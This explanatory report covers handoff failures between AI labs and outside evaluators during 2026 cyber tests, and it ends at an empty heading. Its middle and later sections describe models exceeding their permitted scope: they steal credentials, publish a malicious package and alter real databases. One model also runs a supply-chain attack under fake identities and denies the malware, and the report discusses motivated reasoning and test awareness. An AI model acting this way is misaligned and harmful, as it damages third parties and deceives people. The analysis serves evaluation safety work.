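# Handoff failures between AI labs and third-party evaluators

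## Who does what when an outside organisation tests an AI model?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models (*labs*) often give a new model to an outside organisation for testing before they release it. This organisation, usually called a *third-party evaluator*, may be a company, a nonprofit or a government body. Testing involves a series of *handoffs*, in which one side passes a model, an environment, a piece of information or a duty to the other. A *handoff failure* occurs when something needed for safe or valid testing goes missing in a handoff, or when one side wrongly assumes it is there. The subject became prominent in the summer of 2026, when labs and evaluators disclosed that models being tested for hacking skills had reached real computer systems, in several cases through an internet connection that the lab believed did not exist.

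### Why labs bring in outsiders

Labs also test their own models at length, but outside organisations add variety and independence. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), outside partners bring more diverse environments and scenarios than Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, could build alone. A lab also has a stake in the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that people trust a check on a company's safety claims more when the checker has no conflict of interest. Governments can also draw on national-security information.

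A lab cannot publish everything that bears on a model's safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a way around this problem, because they see the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Outside evaluators include companies, nonprofits and government bodies such as AISI. Irregular is a security company that builds simulated hacking scenarios and calls the labs its customers. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps). It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

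None of these evaluators issues certificates. AISI thought the science was too young for that. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

### Why the safeguards come off

The public version of a model has several layers of protection. The lab trains the model to refuse some requests, runs separate programs called classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests or answers, and monitors use. A hacking test with all of these protections on would largely measure the protections. The evaluator wants to know what the model can do without them, in case somebody gets past them later.

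So evaluators ask for *reduced safeguards*, meaning a model without some of the public version's filters and monitoring. How much is removed varies. AISI asked for the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to avoid harm. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents ran without classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

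Anthropic acknowledges that testing a model without its filters is safe only with proper *containment*, the measures that keep a model's actions inside the test. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the incidents. Without the filters, safety depends mostly on containment. Most handoff problems start because the organisation that removes the filters is often not the one that builds the containment.

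### One test, from design to report

Suppose a lab wants to know whether its next model could help someone break into a company's network. It might use a *capture-the-flag test*, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden item, the "flag". The test suits automation because a computer can check whether the model found the flag.

The evaluator starts before it has the model. AISI's practice was to write, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before connecting to the model. The scenario is based on a view of real threats, which the lab and evaluator may form together. In one scenario described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the model assists a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database. Irregular's engineers then build the *test environment*, which consists of the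 machines, networks, simulated targets and tools the model will work with. (AISI calls a simulated network like this a cyber range.) They invent a company name and check that no real company or website uses it. They also need a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything outside, and a *scope*, the list of targets and actions the test permits. At this stage, the lab receives a description of the scenario, possibly one with little detail. AISI, for instance, wanted to share enough for labs to trust its results without revealing its full method.

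The lab then gives the evaluators access to the model, usually through an API, an interface that programs use to exchange messages. The model runs on the lab's computers, while the commands it writes run on the test environment's machines. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to both versions of the model, access to its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

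A *harness* is the software that gives the model its task and tools and records what it does. A good harness can make a model noticeably more capable. Irregular used its own harness to test GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt, the written instructions that open the task, can come from either party. Anthropic says the prompt in the tests that went wrong was its own, and it included a statement that there was no internet access. Irregular had specified the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should look for it.

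Someone must also decide whether the test machines can reach the internet, because practice varies too much between organisations for anyone to safely assume the setting. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests have no internet connection, and the model is told this. Irregular considers controlled access necessary for some scenarios, because real attackers use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test in July 2026, describes open access as standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time.

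The evaluator then begins the runs. A *run* is one attempt by a model at a test, and its *transcript* is the record of the model's reasoning and actions. Irregular typically carries out thousands of runs before a release with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, testing the new model and at least one older model for comparison and varying the parameters between experiments. At that pace, it matters who holds *stop authority*, the agreed power to halt a test at once without asking the other party. The evaluator can physically halt a test by shutting down the machines, and the lab can do so by cutting the connection to the model.

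Test runs produce transcripts, which show how the model interpreted its task, and network logs, which show where its traffic went. If the model mistakes a real company for a simulated one, the transcript will read like an ordinary exercise, so a reviewer who has only the transcripts can miss that traffic reached a real company. One organisation may hold the transcripts and another the logs.

Finally, the results need interpreting before they are passed on, and the interpretation can change them greatly. METR's evaluation, which used software tasks instead of hacking ones, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours; when it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust.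 The lab then puts a summary in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes METR's doubt about the number and adds OpenAI's own explanation that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. It also gives Irregular's counts (for example, 19 of 197 challenges solved on its newest benchmark) and AISI's, though few readers will have the records behind any of these results.

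### Four arrangements

The steps are much the same from one project to the next, but projects differ in where the machines are and who can inspect them. The table shows roughly who does what unless a contract changes it.

| Arrangement | The lab's view and control | The evaluator's view and control |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator hosts the environment | Controls the model version and its safeguards; can see messages to and from the model; cannot see the evaluator's network | Controls the harness, targets, network and logs; cannot see what the lab runs behind the API |
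| The lab runs an environment that the evaluator built | Controls the model, the prompt and the runs; knows the inside of the environment only as well as the evaluator documented it | Controls the design; sees live runs only if the lab shares them |
| A government body tests on its own systems | As with any outside host, and often less, because the body protects its methods | Controls everything on its side, and may have the power to switch off the lab's filters |
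| Evaluators work inside the lab | Controls the systems and some of what the evaluators may publish | See much of what employees see; change little |

When the evaluator hosts the test environment, each party lacks information about the part the other runs. The lab can see its model send a command to an address, but it can't tell whether the machine there is part of the test or belongs to a real business. The evaluator relies on the lab to say which version of the model is responding.

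Public benchmarks are an extreme form of the second arrangement. OpenAI ran SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 known software vulnerabilities, by itself, and the people who build such a benchmark may not know that a test is happening. Closer collaborations are harder to classify. Anthropic's partners "create and assist in running" some of its tests, and in the 2026 cases Anthropic supplied the prompt and later searched the transcripts, while the environment was Irregular's. Mixed cases like this seem the most prone to handoff failures, because each side can reasonably assume that the other has a better view of the test.

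A government body plays the same technical role as any other outside host, but less information may go back to the lab. AISI ran its July test on virtual machines in its own research environment, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off because it was a trusted partner. It restricts information to named groups, uses code names for companies and individual tests, and has sought guarantees that labs will not log its evaluations. Such a guarantee would prevent a lab from keeping the questions, which it could use for training, but would also prevent the lab from monitoring the runs alongside AISI.

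Evaluators began working inside the lab in autumn 2026, when METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. This arrangement means fewer handoffs between organisations during the work, but information can still be lost at the end. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose the redactions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

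### What gets lost: containment, configuration, assumptions

Handoff failures concern three different objects, and it helps to keep them apart.

The lab and the evaluator need to agree on who is responsible for containing the model. An evaluator might describe its environment as sandboxed, meaning that the model cannot touch the evaluator's other systems, while the lab takes this to mean that the model cannot reach the internet. Both are competent and use the word correctly, but nobody has blocked outgoing traffic. AISI's sandbox in July 2026 fit the evaluator's meaning but not the lab's, since it isolated the agents from the rest of AISI's infrastructure but deliberately left the internet open.

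*Configuration* means the settings in force during a test, including network access, model version and active safeguards. Suppose the lab supplies a model with one classifier still running, and the evaluator reports the resulting low score as a limit of the model. This causes no immediate harm, but the lab may then release a model based on a wrong result. Readers of published scores face a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's system card reports a score of 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's network attack simulations, while Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 94% for the same model. Different settings, a changed set of challenges or chance could explain the gap, but readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

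An *operating assumption* is a belief about the setup that a party relies on without checking. For example, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. Assumptions can also become false over time. Irregular points out that people register new domains all the time, so an invented company name that matched nothing when the engineers chose it may match a real business by the day of the run. Other fields guard against false beliefs with a *read-back*, in which the receiver repeats the message, or its key parts, to the sender, who confirms or corrects it.

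A single incident can involve a wrong setting, a false assumption and an unassigned duty. For example, a network connection may be open while people believe it is closed, and nobody may have been given the job of closing it. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Two organisations can correctly agree today that the network is shut and still have nobody responsible for noticing if it opens tomorrow.

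Many faults in AI testing are not handoff failures. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR owned and was responsible for protecting both the key and the access point, and neither incident resulted from a lab's mistaken belief. One way to identify a handoff failure is to ask whether the mistake would have persisted if one organisation had done both jobs and held all the records. The answer is sometimes unclear, since two teams inside one lab can misunderstand each other as badly as two companies can. But a manager in that lab can compare both teams' settings, whereas a lab and an outside evaluator see only as much of each other's systems as they have agreed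 to show.

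## What went wrong in the tests run with Irregular in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, models from four labs reached the open internet during hacking tests that Irregular had built, and broke into the systems of real organisations. The test environment was connected to the internet, though the labs thought it wasn't, so the models could get out without defeating any barrier. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from Anthropic, which has published far more about its incidents than OpenAI, Meta or Google have about theirs.

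### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents across six runs. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April.

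This count was too low. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had left the search to AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while assembling files for METR and found a fourth incident in it. The incident dated from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and brought the total to seven runs.

Because its first search had missed the fourth incident, Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

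Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate across its own advanced simulations at below one in 10,000. Neither figure is the chance that a model attacks a real system when it can. Estimating that would require the number of runs that had an open connection and the number of those in which the model got stuck inside the test, and neither company has published these.

### Four incidents, seven runs

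All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests. Besides making the false statement about internet access, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. After a long, unsuccessful attack on the simulated company, it came across a real company with nearly the same name. It noted in its reasoning that the site was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. No run ended on the grounds that the target was real. Across the four runs, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and in at least one run it altered user records.

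Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company, and in its reasoning it treated the public internet as part of the simulation. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that security company's database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

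An internal research model lost its target partway through a test because the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model investigated whether the internet it could now see was real, concluded it was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company's name.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it gained control of a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

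The tests had other faults besides the open connection. In the last two incidents, something else in the test broke first, and Anthropic's own software was partly to blame for the January incident. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run from the moment its target disappeared, but told the model it could end the task without penalty if it had a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every replay. A working way to end the task might therefore have prevented at least that incident, even with the network open.

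The location of the opening also varied. Opus 4.7 worked from a machine with a direct connection, while the internal research model's connection ran through the machines it had been set to attack. An engineer who tested only the machine a model worked from, and found it sealed, could have approved an environment that was still open.

### One invented name, several labs

The Opus 4.7 incident was possible because the invented company name matched a real, little-known domain that Irregular's check had missed. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain. Irregular says that the site lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily exploit it.

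Models from more than one lab attacked this domain. When Opus 4.7 got in, it found accounts that earlier intruders had apparently created. Anthropic suspects those intruders were other AI instances.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on 4 August. OpenAI's models had also been falsely told that there was no internet access. One of them exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. At the time of the disclosure, Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

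Meta confirmed a similar case the next day. Pearl (2026), in *Uh-Oh. Which Company's AI Model Is Reportedly a Hacker Now, Too?*, quoted a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for letting the model online. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta had told the model to hack a fictitious company, but it broke into a real company whose website used the same name. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* later reported that the model was a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1, that the test took place in early July, and that the model had both read from and changed the website's database.

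Google was the last of the four to go public, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May during tests that Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company and that the model used basic techniques. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that the companies suffered no damage (*Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, Xinhua, 2026).

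Irregular maintains that all of this was one issue. In early August, its spokesperson called the first three labs' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In its post of 14 August, Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario".

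That last claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and that the January one came from another challenge in the same environment. Only the Opus 4.7 incident depended on a matching name. It seems more likely that all the cases share an open connection, and that a matching name explains the Opus 4.7, OpenAI and Meta cases and at least part of Google's.

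Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four labs independently losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one badly configured environment is a problem with managing a supplier. This seems mostly right, but the labs seem to share some responsibility. The known incidents run from January to July, and in those six months none of the four labs noticed that their models could get online.

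### What the parties say about the open connection

There are at least six public explanations of why the connection was open, and they don't quite agree.

| Account | Why the connection was open | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and a "misconfiguration" that neither side knew about | What the two sides had misunderstood |
| OpenAI, 4 August | A misconfiguration in tests "intended to be isolated from the internet" | Whether anyone had checked the isolation |
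| Meta, 5 August, in Pearl | A misconfiguration by Irregular | What Meta had asked Irregular to set up |
| Irregular, 14 August | Access was "unintentionally made available"; further down, access "was enabled" | Who enabled it, when and for which tests |
| An unnamed source, in Sabin | The labs and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access | Which labs, and which procedures |
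| Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, 3 November, in EconoTimes | Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for these tests; Lahav also cited time pressure | Why the labs believed the controls were on |

The main disagreement is about what people intended. Anthropic calls the problem both a "misconfiguration", which implies that both sides wanted the network closed and somebody got a setting wrong, and a "misunderstanding", which implies that they had different ideas of what the setup was supposed to be. Anthropic adds that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until late July. But if Irregular also believed the network was closed, it is unclear what the two companies had misunderstood.

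The accounts could be reconciled if Irregular's environments of this type had internet access unless someone turned it off, the labs assumed it was off, and nobody was responsible for checking. That would fit both the source's remark that the tests typically had internet access and Lahav's account that the controls existed but nobody had configured them for these tests. This is a guess, though, and the source is anonymous. Irregular also told The Wall Street Journal that Gemini was not supposed to be able to get online, which sounds more like a plain error.

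In its post, Irregular used "human oversight", meaning a mistake rather than supervision, only to explain why the invented name matched a real domain. It referred to "setup issues" for the open connection and gave no cause. Some press coverage has applied "human oversight" to the whole affair, as in the CyberScoop headline *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

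Lahav's account is the most specific, but it comes second-hand, from EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg report. Lahav said that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, presumably the day it learned of the problem, since the incidents span half a year. Time pressure is believable, given Irregular's short turnaround, but it explains one rushed setup better than a fault that recurred from January to July, because each new round of testing was another chance to notice the fault.

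Outside experts were unimpressed by Irregular's post. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* lists what the post left out: the total number of incidents, dates, the names of the people responsible for the fixes, and any discussion of the incidents that did not involve the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that nothing in the post was "falsifiable by an outside reader". He also found three different explanations for the matching name: that Irregular had made a mistake, that the domain was too obscure to find, and that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Woodward thinks only one of these can be the real cause.

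Woodward is slightly too strict, since engineers can make a mistake because a domain is obscure. But the third explanation is an alternative to the other two, because the domain either existed when the engineers checked or it didn't. That determines whether Irregular needed to check better or more often. One of The Record's own complaints looks mistaken, because Irregular did state in its post that the affected parties had been notified.

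The biggest gap in every account is that nobody has said publicly which message, document or conversation the mistake came from. Anthropic may have asked for a closed network and Irregular failed to provide it. Irregular may have described an open network in documentation that nobody at Anthropic read closely. Or the subject may never have come up, because each side thought the answer was obvious. A fix for one of these failures might do nothing for the others. Irregular's promise of a clearer process for documenting each test's "setup, assumptions, and parameters" suggests that the written record was thin, but it doesn't settle which failure happened.

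In an August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked for some of the missing information: the full instructions the model received, whether the task was solvable as designed, and complete transcripts. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* The messages Meta and Irregular exchanged before the test would also help explain the handoff.

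### Operational failure or alignment failure?

The parties have also disagreed about how much the models are to blame, and Anthropic has changed its mind on this. On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure here means that the model itself behaves in a way its developers do not want, rather than that people set it up badly.

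This first view had reasonable support. Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something and had falsely told them they were in a simulation. In their written reasoning, the models often described the real systems they met as parts of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the most recent of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real.

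A month later, on 31 August, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which still described a failure of operational security but added two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, because the claim relied on the models' own reports of their beliefs.

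Experiments support the harsher view. Researchers at Anthropic resumed the incident transcripts from chosen points after changing the evidence shown to the model. They also showed pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the run. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the real internet, and something about the run led it to interpret the same evidence differently.

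Mythos 5 was also rather insensitive to whether the target was real. Adding hints that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

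Opus 4.7, by contrast, generally accepted that the company was real, and its behavior depended on what it was told about permission. In unmodified replays, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages and data, when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when they added an explicit prohibition from the operator. These results make it fairly likely that a clear statement of scope in Anthropic's prompt would have prevented the incident that Anthropic at first considered its most serious.

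The same remedy would have been less reliable with Mythos 5. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the situation, in which the prompt stated a scope but the task could only be solved by going outside it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

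The internal research model stopped, which Anthropic at first presented as encouraging, but it may have done so by chance. In replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These experiments are limited because they concern a handful of transcripts, AI graders scored most of the results, and an edited transcript is not the same as a fresh run. In the simulated version, a model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct, so its behaviour there may be less alarming than the percentages suggest. Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal states gave weak evidence of unspoken doubts in Mythos 5, which the company doesn't treat as decisive.

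Other parties have stayed closer to the first view. Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment. Irregular wrote that the matching-name incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model, and Lahav has said that the models did what the tests asked of them. Anthropic's revised view deserves more weight, at least for Anthropic's models, because it is supported by published experiments and is unfavourable to the company's own product. It is unclear whether it also applies to the OpenAI, Meta and Google models, since those labs have not published comparable work.

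The handoff failure remains important. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic also passed on its mistaken belief that the network was isolated to the models through the prompt, which gave them a reason to explain away what they saw. The lab and the evaluator therefore could not count on the models to notice the mistake.

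### The safeguards that could have caught the fault

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who called keeping a test off the internet one of the "basic control measures". It also cites an unnamed person who said Irregular was able to cut off access entirely within days of the first disclosures. Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which in these tests another company had built. Both companies had other chances to catch the fault, and some would have worked even if nobody had suspected an open connection. The table covers only Anthropic's four incidents because the other labs have disclosed too little.

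| Safeguard | Who could have applied it | Did anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on the isolation controls | Irregular | No, by Lahav's account |
| Test every route to the internet before the first run | Irregular; Anthropic could have asked for proof or tried it | Apparently not; neither company knew of the opening until July |
| Write down the setup and have both sides confirm it | Both | Unknown; Irregular has since promised a clearer process |
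| Check the invented name against real domains | Irregular | Yes, during design, but the check missed the match |
| State in the prompt which systems are off limits | Anthropic, using Irregular's list of addresses | No |
| Keep the target running and give the model a way to quit | Irregular for the target; Anthropic for its harness | Not reliably; one target shut down mid-run, and in another run the quit command failed |
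| Watch runs live and halt any that leave the test | Both | Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but nobody halted these runs |
| Review network logs | Both, depending on who held them | Not thoroughly enough to notice |
| Review transcripts afterwards | Both, depending on who held them | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample before July |
| Leave the public version's classifiers on | Anthropic | No, deliberately, though they would have blocked the three main incidents |

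## Which other incidents were handoff failures, and which were not?

On 4 August 2026, five days after Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, AISI reported that models in one of its own tests had also targeted real people and organisations. Both sets of incidents occurred in hacking tests with classifiers disabled and a live internet connection, and both involved Mythos 5. But the labs thought the network in Irregular's tests was closed, whereas AISI had deliberately given its models internet access.

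### The AISI incident

AISI ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the ranges, with 122 runs in total. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven, says the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures don't reliably show how often each model misbehaves, because a single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and some agents left messages and accounts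 that later agents found and used.

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that a target is likely to install. It chose an open-source project unrelated to the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes the mix-up to coincidental matches in keywords and network records. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code, invented people to vouch for it, and wrote to the real maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and supported the denial from a second fake account. A human maintainer refused the change. The software developer Willison (2026), citing AISI's technical report, noted that the agent came closest to succeeding when a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment,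 which briefly gave the agent access there.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It looked for a way into the range using real outside accounts and services, including an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. It also exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, though the setup did not work.

AISI discovered all this on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases had narrowly avoided harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

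### Faults inside AISI

In its prompt, AISI identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it did not specify what they could do on the open internet. AISI had intended the boundary to be the edge of the simulated range, but had not thought it clearly necessary to state this to models with alignment training.

That belief was an operating assumption, but no information was lost between two organisations. AISI left out an instruction that it should have given the model. A lab running the same test alone could easily have left it out too, as Anthropic did in its prompt for the Irregular tests.

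AISI also made an error in the prompt. In some runs, the wording misled the agent into believing it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. The error cannot explain every case, since some agents went beyond that scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI set up and ran the task, so it could have caught the mistake without asking anyone.

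AISI was also responsible for the monitoring. The alarm came from a system that monitored AISI's network in general, and AISI had built nothing to track the agents as they worked. The agents had been acting out of scope for up to three days before the alarm.

### Would a clear limit have been enough?

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), included an experiment directly relevant to the missing instruction.

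On a long task, the harness periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a shorter summary so the model does not run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

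With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A plain prohibition cut the attacks from every sample to about one in eight. This supports AISI's view that the missing instruction contributed to the incident, and it fits Anthropic's finding that an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in replays of its own incident. But even a perfect prompt might not have prevented the attack. The rate could be lower if the rule were in the prompt, where operators normally put it, because a model may give it more weight there than in a summary of its own work.

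Mythos 5 also had enough information to recognise the danger. Because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, the model often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the test's designers, but many human programmers keep such files. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Like Anthropic in August, they call this motivated reasoning.

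The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for Anthropic's newer models. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so AISI can't tell whether they are safer or just better at recognising a test.

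AISI had unusually good access for this work. Under an agreement with Anthropic, a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group read redacted ones. But Järviniemi and colleagues still lacked information about how the models were trained, which only the labs have. They say they would need it to explain the behaviour with confidence.

The jump from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5 may be the most useful result for anyone planning a test. An evaluator that judged an open network acceptable for the older model could not safely assume it was acceptable for the newer one. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

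### Who should have reconsidered the open network?

AISI had weighed and accepted the risk of internet access for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Of all AISI's faults, this comes closest to a handoff failure, because a good decision needed information from both AISI and the labs. AISI knew the network, the prompt and the monitoring, but the labs were better placed to know how their newest models behaved on long and frustrating tasks.

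The labs must have known that AISI could run their models without classifiers, since they had given it this ability as a trusted partner. It is less clear what they knew about the network. AISI describes open access as common practice in frontier testing, so people at both labs probably had at least a general idea. Anthropic wrote in October that open access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests, but by then it had worked closely with AISI on the investigation, so this doesn't establish what it knew in July. OpenAI described the network setting in its statement but didn't say whether it had approved the setting, or had even heard of it before AISI reported the incident on 3 August. In its first public response, which Axios quoted in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about safe evaluation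 and said it looked forward to learning more with AISI while it carried out its own investigation.

AISI's post describes the decision as AISI's own and doesn't mention anyone asking the labs to reassess the setup. OpenAI's response also suggests that no one asked. On 4 August it said it would review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. OpenAI would have had less reason to promise this if it had recently settled these matters with AISI, though it may only have been tightening existing rules.

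The timing makes the lapse harder to excuse. AISI's runs started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and AISI published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On 23 July, Anthropic had begun the review that turned up Mythos 5's attack on real systems in one of Irregular's tests.

A warning from Anthropic might have stopped those runs, but Anthropic had only just begun to look and may have had nothing to pass on. But AISI had enough reason to pause without a warning, because OpenAI's disclosure was public and AISI had its own results showing cheating. Most of the fault was therefore AISI's. A smaller part was in the handoff between AISI and the labs, because nobody seems to have been responsible for reopening the question whenever a lab supplied a more capable model.

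Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models without classifiers or any network sandbox attacked real targets. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. Willison's verdict is a little harsh for any single run, since 112 of the 122 stayed within bounds, but it is fair for an organisation that runs such tests routinely, because even a small chance per run grows over many runs.

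### Wrong versions and wrong settings

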